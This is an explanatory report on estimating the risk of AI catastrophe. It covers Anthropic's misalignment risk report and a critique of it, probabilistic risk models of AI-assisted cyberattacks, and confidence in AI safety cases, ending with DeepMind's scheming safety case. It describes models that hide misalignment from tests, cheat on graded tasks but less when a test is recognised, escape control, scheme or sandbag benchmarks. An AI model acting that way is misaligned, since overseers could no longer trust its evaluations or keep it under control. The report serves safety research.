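The conclusion can be unlikely even if each step is likely. If each step has a 90% chance of holding once the earlier ones have, all four have a 66% chance of holding. At 80% each, the chance falls to 41%. Anthropic attaches no percentages to the steps, so readers cannot tell how likely the conclusion is. Mowshowitz particularly doubts the detection step, which depends on a dangerous kind of misalignment looking different from the minor kinds that Anthropic already detects and tolerates.

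The argument from repeated attempts is weaker for irreversible harm, because a model that escapes may need to succeed only once. Anthropic assesses this case separately and again concludes that it would probably prevent the harm. Mowshowitz is not convinced that Anthropic could reliably stop a future model from escaping, and he sees no reason to assume that an escape by Model 2 would be harmless. Anthropic thinks its models are less likely to misuse their access when customers use them than when they are used in-house, because customers use them less and more cautiously, but it rates mitigation in customers' deployments as only "somewhat likely".

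### Misalignment that nobody has found

For unknown pervasive misalignment, Anthropic combines four arguments. The contents list of its report gives the strength of each:

| Source of evidence | Anthropic's conclusion |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Claude models | Unlikely |
| Experiments that deliberately train models to be misaligned | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training that produced the current models | Somewhat unlikely |
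| The alignment assessment, a set of tests of how the models behave | Unlikely |
| All four together (Claim 3) | Very unlikely |

Earlier models had similar training and showed no severe pervasive misalignment. Anthropic produced pervasively misaligned models in experiments, but it had to train them to be misaligned, and their misbehaviour was easy to spot. Anthropic thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce a model that misbehaves in use without having shown similar behaviour in training. It also believes that its alignment assessment provides many chances to detect a misaligned model, and that a model's ability to recognise tests only partly undermines the assessment.

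Several moderate arguments can combine into a strong one if they are independent. If each of the four arguments cut the odds of misalignment fivefold, together they would cut them 625-fold. But the evidence from earlier models and from the alignment assessment holds only if Anthropic would have noticed a problem. If models can hide their misalignment, both arguments fail, and the true reduction is much smaller.

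Mowshowitz accepts Claim 3, assuming Model 2 resembles other Claude models, but disputes how much the alignment assessment adds. The assessment's value depends on how a dangerously misaligned model would behave in a test, and such a model has the strongest reason to behave well when it recognises one. An average over mostly harmless models would understate the problem.

In Claim 4, Anthropic argues similarly, but less confidently, about context-dependent misalignment, which is harder to find because it shows up less often. Anthropic adds that a model would have to do many difficult things right to cause a catastrophe and that current models aren't capable enough. Mowshowitz thinks Claim 4 is probably true but finds the arguments weak, and says they mostly amount to "our experience suggests this".

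An Anthropic experiment shows why such misalignment is hard to rule out. Researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek reward, meaning it would do whatever earned a high score from its grader. The model often cheated on graded tasks. When the researchers presented a coding task as a test for cheating, it cheated significantly less, often reasoning that the test rewarded honesty. Where nothing suggested a grader, it looked well aligned. A model can therefore misbehave in one setting but look better behaved in others, including a test designed to catch the misbehaviour. Because the researchers created this behaviour on purpose, the experiment provides little evidence of how often it arises by accident.

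The experiment also makes it harder to separate pervasive from context-dependent misalignment. Mowshowitz notes that the triggering context could be a model's confidence that nobody is testing it. Such a model might be misaligned in most of its real work and still be classed as context-dependent, which sounds narrower.

Claim 6, that Anthropic would prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment if it existed, is the weakest of its claims about safeguards. Anthropic considers this only "somewhat likely" and relies more on Claim 3, that no such misalignment exists. Mowshowitz thinks even "somewhat likely" is too high. Pervasive misalignment that remains unknown has, by definition, escaped notice, so safeguards that depend on noticing it have probably already failed.

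### One wording, two risks thirty times apart

The term for unknown pervasive misalignment shows how much room the words leave. Suppose two readers agree on how much harm it would do. One takes "very unlikely" to mean 0.5%, and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" to mean that safeguards prevent 80% of the harm and let 20% through:

0.5% × 20% = 0.1%

The other takes the probability of occurrence to be 5% and the unmitigated share to be 60%:

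5% × 60% = 3%

The two readers' results differ by a factor of 30, because their estimates differ by a factor of 10 for the occurrence and a factor of 3 for the safeguards. If both agreed that the harm would be a million deaths, one would expect 1,000 deaths and the other 30,000. An unmitigated share of 60% does stretch the meaning of "somewhat likely", since safeguards would then prevent less than half of the harm, but capping the share at 50% would still leave a 25-fold difference.

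The readers may also disagree about how well a misaligned model can hide, not just about vocabulary. Their figures for occurrence are close to the 0.55% and 5.3% from the testing example, where that was the only difference. Someone who doubts Claim 1 should raise both factors, because a model that hides from tests will probably hide from monitors too.

A reader who is 90% sure of the lower pair of figures and gives the higher pair a 10% chance should therefore average the two products:

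0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 3% = 0.39%

More than three quarters of this risk comes from the possibility the reader considers unlikely. Multiplying the factors' averages would give 0.95% × 24% ≈ 0.23%, which is too low because the two factors tend to be high together.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic concluded from its claims that covered risk was very low, but then set the rating at "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents and increased uncertainty. The Next Web quotes Anthropic as saying that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'".

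Raising a rating because of doubt is reasonable, since the calculation above shows that a 10% doubt can nearly quadruple an expected risk. But that calculation puts the doubt into the factors, while Anthropic added most of it at the end. Anthropic did say it was less confident in the evidence from its misalignment experiments because OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Beyond that, readers can't tell which factors the incidents changed or by how much, so they can't judge whether raising the rating by one step was enough.

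Anthropic arguably could not have rated the total risk "very low", because it rated the risk from engineered misalignment as low in Claim 8, and a sum of risks cannot be smaller than one of its parts. Mowshowitz makes this point and says he would lean towards "medium".

None of these ratings has a clear boundary. Anthropic carefully defines misalignment, pervasiveness, severity and several other terms, but Mowshowitz does not think there is a strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium", and he calls the conclusion "kind of vibey". So the readers who arrived at 0.1% and 3% might both call the result "low", and readers who agreed on a number might still choose different words for it.

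Anthropic's earlier reports used similar terms but had a less formal structure. In the *2025 pilot risk report* (October 2025), Bowman and colleagues made three general claims about Claude Opus 4. They were "moderately confident" that it had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without detection. They did not think these points were enough on their own, so they also examined nine pathways separately. The pilot's lead author said in a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, that the team ended up defending a few dozen small claims and then wrote a couple of pages on each pathway to fit the evidence together.

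In February 2026 Anthropic used the same eight pathways as in August, according to SOFX's *Anthropic safety report finds AI model assisted chemical weapon development in testing*. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 based its argument on the company's experience with earlier models, its alignment assessment and the model's inability to undermine that assessment. The last of these resembles Claim 1 from August. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* gives the risk rating as "very low but not negligible", which is nearly the same as in the pilot.

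When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview in April 2026, it kept the grade at "very low" but said the risk was "higher than for previous models". In August it changed the grade, while saying that its arguments probably still supported the old one. The history of the grade therefore doesn't reliably show how Anthropic's estimate of the risk changed.

### What the formula leaves out, and what it adds

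Claim 7 is that the threat modelling is sufficient, so pathways outside the list of eight add little risk. Anthropic argues that it searched carefully for ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe and that, for each one it found, the harm is unlikely or safeguards would catch it. Mowshowitz objects that success against known dangers is weak evidence about unlisted ones. Anthropic prepared for the eight specifically, so they are not a fair sample of what might go wrong. He also thinks that Anthropic concentrates on intentional harm and neglects models that do serious damage as a side effect of pursuing something else.

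Under Claim 8, Anthropic argues that getting a capable backdoor past its checks would be difficult and that few people would want to cause a catastrophe. The argument about motive is incomplete because, as Mowshowitz points out, someone could tamper with a model for a limited purpose and cause far worse harm than they intended.

The best argument for breaking the risk into claims is that it lets critics say exactly where they disagree. Mowshowitz accepts Claims 2 and 3 with reservations, finds the support for Claim 4 weak and rejects Claims 6 and 7. If Anthropic had published only the word "low", he could not have shown where the reasoning failed. He had expected stronger arguments and came away modestly less confident that the risk is low, though he is grateful that Anthropic publishes the reports. The LessWrong post *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* reports no worry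 about the Claude models of the time and calls the 2025 pilot's conclusion unsurprising, but likewise praises the pilot as an important precedent because a developer had made something like a safety case for a model.

The structure also gave internal critics specific claims to challenge. Anthropic had Mythos 5 check a draft against the company's internal messages, documents and code for misstatements, omissions and excessive redactions. The Next Web reports that the model took 24 minutes and began by declaring its conflict of interest. It questioned the evidence for Claim 3 because a developer that knows what its assessment will measure may end up training models to do well on it, a concern Mowshowitz shares. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low.

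## How are probabilities of catastrophe calculated?

Analysts can't calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe by counting past ones, so they estimate it from the smaller events that might lead to one. They describe how the harm would happen, assign a probability or a quantity to each step, and calculate the result. Engineers call this probabilistic risk assessment. Anthropic's August report also multiplied factors, but it described them in words. Probabilistic risk assessment uses numbers, so anyone who doubts a factor can change it and see how much the result changes.

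In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) trace the method to the nuclear and aerospace industries. They credit the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study with the first large-scale use of the method's two main diagrams, the fault tree and the event tree.

### From a scenario to a probability

An assessment starts with a scenario, a specific account of who or what causes the harm and by what steps. For example, a terrorist wants an AI model's help with a biological weapon. All the figures in this example are invented.

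A fault tree starts from a bad outcome and works backwards to what must go wrong. Here the outcome is that the terrorist gets working instructions. The terrorist has to get past the safeguards, either by tricking the model (20% likely) or by using a copy without safeguards (5%), and the instructions have to be correct (10%). An OR gate joins alternatives, such as the two ways past the safeguards. The terrorist is stopped only if both fail, so the chance of getting past is 1 − 0.80 × 0.95 = 24%. An AND gate joins things that must all happen, and their probabilities multiply, so the chance that the terrorist gets working instructions is 24% × 10% = 2.4%.

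An event tree works forwards from there and splits wherever events could go either way. The police might miss the plot (30%), and if they do, health authorities might fail to contain the outbreak (20%). The branch that ends in catastrophe has a probability of 30% × 20% = 6%, so each attempt has a 2.4% × 6% = 0.144% chance of causing one. With ten attempts a year, the annual probability of at least one catastrophe is

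1 − (1 − 0.00144)^10 ≈ 1.4%

This calculation treats the two routes past the safeguards as independent of each other, and does the same for the ten attempts. A Bayesian network can avoid such assumptions. It is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and it gives each event a probability for every combination of its causes. For example, arrows from "the terrorist is a trained biologist" to several steps can show that training makes each of those steps more likely. Analysts can also update the network with new evidence, such as a test result.

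This flexibility requires many probabilities. An event with ten yes-or-no causes needs 2^10 = 1,024 of them. The arrows also can't form a loop, so a standard network can't show attackers and defenders reacting to each other. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends Bayesian networks partly because they don't require a history of catastrophic failures. Without that history, the probabilities usually come from expert judgement.

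### Carrying ranges through the calculation

Analysts are rarely sure of their inputs, so they give each one a range. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a random value for each input from its range, calculates the result and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the inputs make the final estimate.

The next example, also invented, is about ransomware, malicious software that criminals use to lock a company's files and demand payment. Annual harm is the number of attempts times the chance of success times the harm per success. The brackets show 90% ranges. Each input follows a lognormal distribution, so it is as likely to be more than twice its median as less than half of it.

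| | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Annual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 2,000 (500 to 8,000) | 10% (5% to 20%) | $200,000 ($50,000 to $800,000) | $40 million ($5 million to $320 million) |
| With AI | 4,000 (500 to 32,000) | 20% (10% to 40%) | $200,000 ($50,000 to $800,000) | $160 million ($12 million to $2.1 billion) |

Multiplying the three lowest values in the top row gives $1.25 million, and the three highest give $1.28 billion. The 90% range for annual harm is much narrower because independent inputs are rarely all low or all high at once.

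The two ranges for annual harm overlap heavily, which makes the effect of AI look more uncertain than it is. Harm per success is the same unknown quantity in both rows, so it cancels out when an analyst compares them. A simulation that draws one value for it in each run and uses that value for both rows gives a tighter estimate of the increase than of either total.

The $40 million and $160 million figures are medians, so half the results are above and half below. The mean, which is the expected harm, is higher because a few draws are very costly. It is about $89 million without AI and $555 million with it. AI quadruples the median but raises the expected harm sixfold because it widens the range of results as well as shifting it upward.

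### Why dependence matters

Two safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will both fail 1% of the time if their failures are independent. If the second fails in half the cases where the first does, both will fail 5% of the time, which is five times as often. Testing each safeguard separately would not reveal this, because the second still fails in only 10% of all cases. Failures may well be dependent in AI systems, for example when a filter and a monitor trained on similar data miss the same disguised request.

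Attack steps depend on each other in a similar way. Suppose half of companies have weak security, where each step of a three-step attack succeeds 90% of the time, and half have strong security, where each step succeeds 10% of the time. Averaged over all companies, each step has a 50% chance of success. Treating the steps as independent gives a 12.5% chance that all three succeed, but the true rate is (0.9³ + 0.1³) / 2 = 36.5%, because an attacker who gets through the first step is probably inside a company with weak security.

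The estimate also depends on whether the uncertain inputs vary together. If attempts, success and harm in the ransomware example were always high or low together, the 90% range without AI would widen to the extremes of $1.25 million and $1.28 billion. The median would stay at $40 million, but the expected harm would rise from $89 million to about $370 million.

Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume their inputs are independent, and that this assumption is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection. But estimating every dependence soon becomes impractical, since five inputs form 10 pairs and ten inputs form 45. An estimate of a dependence can also be so uncertain that including it doesn't improve the risk model.

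### SaferAI's six steps

The most detailed attempt to apply these methods to AI comes from SaferAI, the organisation that scored the developers' frameworks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios. In their cyber example, combining types of attacker, target and method gives 560 possibilities. They keep a few that are realistic, mostly common in the historical record, and likely to change with AI.
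2. Break each scenario into factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that each step succeeds and the harm from a successful attack.
3. Estimate every factor for a world in which attackers make little or no use of AI, from historical rates, past cases and expert review.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI system can do. The researchers use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, because they are cheap and work for many models.
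5. Ask experts what each factor would become if attackers had an AI that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Fit a probability distribution to each answer and run a Monte Carlo simulation through a Bayesian network to get a range for annual harm.

For misuse, the calculation is

annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) × harm per success

where each p is the probability that one step succeeds.

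In the fifth step, experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. They then discuss their answers as a group and estimate again. Murray and colleagues tested one reviewer of their baseline figures by secretly falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, and the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This suggests that a reviewer can catch planted errors, but a test of one reviewer is weak evidence that the remaining figures are right.

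The method deals with some of the dependence problem. Experts estimate each step for an attacker who has already succeeded at the one before, so they can account for such an attacker probably facing a weaker target. Each run of the simulation also takes all its values from the same expert, which preserves that expert's general optimism or pessimism. However, the method does not link the chance of success to the number of attackers, although easier attacks would probably attract more people. If doubling the success rate also doubled the number of attackers, harm would quadruple instead of double.

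The range of the simulation's results reflects uncertainty about the average annual harm, not how much harm varies from year to year. The top 5% of results therefore do not describe the worst year in twenty.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios. It takes the steps of each attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts hackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access or moving through a network. It measures harm in dollars. Most of the scenarios are far from catastrophic. The worst include a state-level attack that cuts off power to about a million customers.

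The baseline for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms is an example of how the researchers estimate such inputs. They start with about 700 criminal affiliates, who rent ransomware from its makers, and assume that 200 of these are skilled groups of about ten people. They then assume that 40% of those groups attack firms of the right size, that 40% of the remainder both lock and steal data, and that 29% of the groups still left break in through a software flaw. This leaves about ten groups, with a range of 1 to 40. They estimate that each group makes 200 attempts per year, with a range of 75 to 500, and that about 10% of attempts succeed. Multiplying the central figures gives around 200 successful attacks a year.

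The estimated number of attempts depends partly on the assumed success rate. The figure of 200 attempts is a compromise between three estimates. One, 150, is based on how much work a group could manage. The other two, 350 and 400, come from dividing a number of successes by the assumed success rate, so halving that rate to 5% would double them to 700 and 800. An error in the success rate would therefore partly cancel out when it is multiplied by the number of attempts. A simulation that varies the two inputs separately leaves out this effect and exaggerates the spread of the results.

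To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers used two benchmarks. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench of real flaws for which companies had offered rewards. Neither tests social engineering (deceiving people), though some of the attacks depend on it. The experts needed a single level of ability to reason about, but real models solve some hard tasks and fail easier ones. One agent had solved five BountyBench tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47, from easiest to hardest. The researchers added these ranks to get 113, then added up the ranks from 1 for as long as the total stayed within 113. They reached rank 14, where the total was 105. They therefore treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of them, along with three much harder ones.

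Human experts supplied the AI estimates for only one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to provide 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, in two rounds. For the other eight scenarios, the team prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists and had one human expert check the results for implausible values.

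The table compares expected harm with the best AI of October 2025 to expected harm without AI.

| Attack | Attacker | Change in expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Diverting invoice payments through phishing | Amateur | Largest increase |
| Stealing data with bought passwords | One to three people | Increase |
| Stealing login details to sell | One to three people | Increase |
| Flooding a service with traffic | Criminal syndicate | Increase |
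| Ransomware, small or medium-sized firm | Criminal syndicate | Increase |
| Ransomware, large firm | Criminal syndicate | Decrease |
| Sabotage of a regional power utility | Leading state hackers | Increase |
| Sabotage of a major power utility | Leading state hackers | Increase |
| Espionage against a weapons maker | Top national cyber unit | Decrease |

With a hypothetical AI that solves essentially everything in both benchmarks, estimated harm was even higher than with the AI of 2025, and the ranges were wider in almost every scenario. The experts' distribution for small-firm ransomware was so lopsided that its mean lay above the middle half of the results, as in the AI row of the invented example.

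The two decreases may reflect the estimators more than the effects of AI. Claude's rationale was that AI tools would hinder highly skilled attackers. Its ranges were also often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges, which lowers the expected harm even if the median stays the same. In the invented example, halving the width of every range on a logarithmic scale would leave the median without AI at $40 million but cut the expected harm from $89 million to $49 million.

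### Can a language model stand in for experts?

Murray and colleagues checked Claude's estimates against human experts' in the ransomware scenario for which they had both. The probabilities were close, within 6% on average and never more than 15% apart, but Claude's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. Such gaps compound when the quantities are multiplied, so an estimator who put attackers, attempts and harm each at half the right value would understate the total by a factor of eight. The experts' estimate of how much AI increases risk was in places more than ten times as high as Claude's.

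The human estimates may still be wrong, since nobody knows the true figures. One expert seems to have ignored the baseline and gave a value with AI that was only a third of it. Claude sometimes estimated a smaller effect for a more capable AI, even though it had been told that this AI could do everything the weaker one could. The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they disagreed with the group, as people who recognise that they might be wrong should. The correlation between disagreement and range width averaged 0.38, running from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another.

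Jackson and colleagues see promise in simulated experts because real ones are scarce and expensive, but they warn of circularity when AI systems estimate the risk from AI. As models become better at recognising evaluations, their estimates might also become biased in ways that are hard to detect. The results for the eight scenarios without human estimates are best read as Claude's opinion, which was processed with a careful method and checked by one person.

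### Bands instead of points

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader and coarser approach than SaferAI's, which models a few chosen scenarios in depth. Wisakanto and colleagues, at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, worry more about hazards that nobody thought to choose. Assessors work through a list of an AI system's aspects: its capabilities, knowledge of particular fields, affordances (what its environment lets it do) and the parts of society it could affect. They trace pathways forwards from the system to possible harms and backwards from harms to the system. According to Jackson and colleagues, the assessors also consider how both competence and incompetence could cause harm, whereas SaferAI's cyber models cover only deliberate attacks.

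The assessors place likelihood and severity in bands that each span roughly an order of magnitude, instead of giving exact probabilities, and they record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook then combines the results into a report card. In Murray and colleagues' summary of the framework, the suggested way to estimate likelihood is to multiply three probabilities: that a capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if they do.

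Each band stands for a stated range of odds, unlike the grades on most scoring scales, but the bands are wide. If an assessor puts each of three probabilities between 1% and 10%, their product could be anywhere from one in a million to one in a thousand. Wisakanto and colleagues think more precision would be unjustified for events without precedent, and the tenfold gaps between human and simulated experts in the cyber study support this view. Murray and colleagues say the method's thoroughness makes the choice of scenarios systematic but potentially overwhelming.

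### What a simulation cannot reveal

A Monte Carlo simulation varies a model's inputs but uses the same equation every time. If the equation is wrong, more draws make the estimate more precise but don't correct the error. Analysts therefore distinguish uncertainty about the inputs from uncertainty about the model's structure, meaning which steps belong in it and how they connect.

The cyber models contain several structural assumptions that could matter more than any input:

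- Each step either succeeds or fails completely, and an attack needs every step to succeed.
- Defenders do not respond to AI, for instance by using it to find and fix their own flaws.
- Attackers have unrestricted access to the AI. The models therefore do not measure the risk from a model with working safeguards, although the researchers say they could add a factor for this.
- No attack succeeds by a route outside the model.

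Bayesian networks can include a "leak" term for routes that nobody has modelled, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. This may have little effect on the estimate when the modelled attacks are common, but unmodelled routes could account for most of the probability of a catastrophe. If the known routes add up to a one-in-a-million chance and there is a one-in-10,000 chance of an unknown one, the model captures about 1% of the risk.

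A wrong assumption can also distort many estimates at once. All nine risk models in the cyber study rely on benchmark scores, so if an AI system deliberately underperforms or testers fail to bring out its full abilities, every estimate will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect the chance of such an error would outweigh every other input if they included it.

Breaking an estimate into more steps does not reliably improve it. Experts find narrow questions easier to answer, but each extra step forces the modeller to specify one pathway and leave out others. Two experts may also picture different attacks when they answer, so their combined estimates may not describe any attack that could really happen. An expert who estimates the total directly can allow for missing pathways and for defenders' reactions, but then nobody else can see how much weight the expert gave to each.

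Building several models on different assumptions and comparing them can also expose structural errors. Weather forecasters average their models and give more weight to those that have predicted well. AI risk models have no comparable record, so the weights would be guesses too. Jackson and colleagues argue that the comparison is still useful, because wide disagreement shows which assumptions matter most. Comparing models will not expose a mistake they all share.

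A model of nine scenarios also leaves out the harm from every other scenario. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that many current methods in effect give only a lower bound on risk. A lower bound can show that a system is too dangerous, but not that it is safe enough.

Catastrophes make these estimates harder. Murray and colleagues asked experts for ranges around an average, but people struggle to judge how much rare, extreme events add to an average. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such events separately, and note that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a given amount rather than the expected total.

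### Why rough models can still be useful

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They argue that the numbers are still worth publishing because a model can show which steps contribute most to the risk even if its total is far off. In the invented ransomware example, AI doubles both the number of attempts and the chance of success, so the two contribute equally to the fourfold increase in risk. An error in the estimated harm per success would change the totals with and without AI, but the two contributions would still be equal.

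The same model also shows that better information about the number of attempts would help most. With AI, that estimate has the widest range, from 500 to 32,000. If the number were known to be exactly 4,000, the range for annual harm would shrink from $12 million–$2.1 billion to $34 million–$750 million. Knowing the exact chance of success would hardly narrow it.

In the cyber study, no single factor drove the increase in every scenario, though the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. AI tended to help attackers most with running malicious code, gaining initial access and causing the final damage, but this varied a lot between scenarios. A defender could use such results to decide which step to protect first. Jackson and colleagues add that two models may give different dollar totals and still rank the possible protections in the same order, which may be all a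 defender needs. But the ranking is only as reliable as the estimates behind it, which came from Claude in eight of the nine scenarios.

Numbers also make a model easier to prove wrong. One of SaferAI's models predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each ransomware group will carry out many more attacks that both lock files and steal data. Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for companies that track cybercrime to notice. If it does not appear, the model needs revising, although it will be hard to attribute any change in crime to a particular level of AI while both are changing quickly.

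## Can confidence in a safety case be expressed as a probability?

A risk model produces a probability of harm, while a safety case supports a claim, usually that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anyone relying on a safety case needs to know how likely its claim is to be true. Safety engineers have tried for nearly two decades to express that likelihood as a percentage, and they still disagree about whether such percentages mean much.

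AI companies have only begun to write safety cases. In 2024 Anthropic wrote that a safety case should ideally give "a bound on the probability of catastrophe", but it now publishes what it calls risk reports, a less ambitious term. In September 2026 OpenAI described safety cases as an "aspirational north star" in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, and acknowledged how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts, and not deployment. By November OpenAI had listed safety cases in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) among the processes it had introduced.

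### The parts of a safety case

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says a safety case needs a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument linking the two. Critics then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the claim, the evidence or the link between them.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a developer claims that if a new kind of cyberattack appears, it will detect the attack and take its AI offline within seven days. The developer divides this into three sub-claims: monitoring will detect the attack within one day, staff will update the safety case within the next five days, and they will switch the AI off within one day after that. The total stays within seven days only if no time is lost between the steps, so the argument also needs a side-claim that none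 will be. The evidence for the last sub-claim is a successful test of the shutdown procedure. One defeater is that staff who follow the procedure in a test might not follow it under pressure.

A probability can enter a safety case in several places. The developer can put one in the main claim, for example that the chance of an attack causing more than $1 billion of damage in a year is below 1%. The evidence has to justify that figure. Assessors can also attach a probability to each sub-claim, such as a 60% chance that monitoring detects every new attack within a day, or state how confident they are in the whole argument. Barrett and colleagues compare this last figure to a weather forecaster's record. If it is sunny on 19 of every 20 days for which she forecasts sun, people can be 95% confident in her forecasts, but the 95% describes her forecasting, not the weather.

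The stronger a safety case's main claim, the harder it is to justify high confidence in it. A developer will struggle to justify high confidence that its system poses no cyber risk, but could be more confident that the risk is below some limit. Two confidence figures are therefore comparable only if the claims are equally strong. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk. Unless the developer says how much risk is unacceptable, readers cannot tell what 95% confidence that the system is safe enough means.

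### Logic first, numbers later

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who study the safety of computer systems, proposed a stricter way of building safety cases in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). Barrett and colleagues chose it for their study because it is among the most developed approaches to measuring confidence.

The developer first makes a positive case. Each step from sub-claims to a claim must be logically valid, meaning that the claim has to be true if the sub-claims are. Evidence never logically guarantees a claim, so assessors set a threshold for its strength and, if the evidence passes, treat the claim as true for the rest of the argument. The next step is a search for doubts about the case, called defeaters, which the developer must answer or remove by changing the system or the case. The developer lists any doubts that remain, assesses the risk from each and decides whether to accept it.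 The aim is to challenge the case so thoroughly that no credible doubt could change the decision.

Barrett and colleagues had difficulty assessing the remaining doubts in their example. One was that monitoring might take longer than a day to detect a new kind of attack. To assess that risk, experts would have to estimate how likely such an attack is and how much damage it would do. But the developer relies on monitoring because nobody can predict what new attacks will look like.

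### How small doubts add up

Suppose that a case rests on ten claims, all of which must be true, and that assessors are 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, confidence in all ten together is

0.95^10 ≈ 60%

Assessors often don't know how the claims depend on each other, but they can still calculate a minimum. Each claim has a 5% chance of being false, so the chance that at least one is false cannot exceed ten times 5%:

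1 − 10 × 0.05 = 50%

Bloomfield and Rushby call this the sum of doubts. Barrett and colleagues list independence among its assumptions, but the minimum holds even without independence.

| How the ten claims are related | Confidence that all are true |
|---|---|
| No two are ever false together | 50% |
| Independent | 60% |
| All true or all false together | 95% |

Dependence between claims raises confidence here because the case needs every claim to be true. It lowers confidence when a developer offers two alternative arguments for the same claim and needs only one to be right. As with two safeguards, the second argument adds less if both tend to fail together.

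In the cyberattack example, Barrett and colleagues assumed 60% confidence in detection, 90% in updating the safety case and 80% in the shutdown. Multiplying these gives 43%, and including the four side-claims lowers the product to 20%. The sum-of-doubts method gives a confidence below zero, which they round up to zero. To be 95% confident in this fragment, assessors would need about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven components, and a complete safety case has many more. For 99.99% confidence in a case with 100 components, the sum-of-doubts method would require 99.9999% confidence in each.

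Multiplying the confidence in each claim means that adding a claim can never raise the total, so careful work can look worse than careless work. One developer might say it is 90% confident that its monitoring works. Another might break the same claim into five steps, examine them all and be 97% confident in each, but multiplying those gives only 86%. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors raise the figure by hand to reward a more detailed argument, but Barrett and colleagues call such adjustments ad hoc and subjective.

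### How strongly does the evidence favour a claim?

Assessors can be confident in a claim without much evidence for it, because they may have believed it from the start. Confirmation measures isolate the effect of the evidence by comparing the claim's probability before and after it. One measure, named after the economist John Maynard Keynes, is the logarithm of the ratio of the later probability to the earlier one. Another, named after the philosopher Ellery Eells, subtracts the earlier probability from the later one. A likelihood ratio instead divides the probability of the evidence if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false.

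The following table applies these to two invented claims.

| | Before the evidence | After the evidence | After ÷ before | After − before | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim A | 90% | 94% | 1.04 | 4 points | 1.7 |
| Claim B | 20% | 60% | 3 | 40 points | 6 |

Claim A is more probable than claim B, even though the evidence for B is much better. An assessor who saw only the final probabilities would not know that nearly all the confidence in A came from prior belief.

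The same reasoning shows when a further test is worth running. Suppose that assessors are 60% confident in a claim after one test, and that a system for which the claim is true would certainly pass another. If the new test is so similar to the first that they already put the chance of a pass at 98%, a pass raises their confidence only to 61%. If it is different enough that they put the chance at 70%, a pass raises their confidence to 86%. A developer that reports twenty passed tests may therefore have less evidence than one that reports three, if the twenty are nearly identical.

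### The review of DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm even if its aims were bad. It reasoned that a model would need both situational awareness (a grasp of its own circumstances) and the stealth of a top human to cause such harm. Its tests suggested that Gemini lacked at least one of the two.

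*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examined this argument using Assurance 2.0. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They read the case separately and wrote down their doubts before comparing them, so that they would not copy each other. They then checked the logic, worked out how a model inside Google might cause harm, weighed the evidence and built three counter-cases against the most important parts of the argument. DeepMind clarified the main claim at the start and was able to comment on a draft, but was otherwise little involved.

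Many of the faults concerned what DeepMind was claiming. It had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers supplied their own thresholds, including losses above $1 billion or more than 100 deaths. It had not described the tools and safeguards around the model. "Internal deployment" could have meant use by a research team or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind wrote in the text that the model was "almost certainly incapable" of such harm, but wrote in the diagram that it "could not" cause it.

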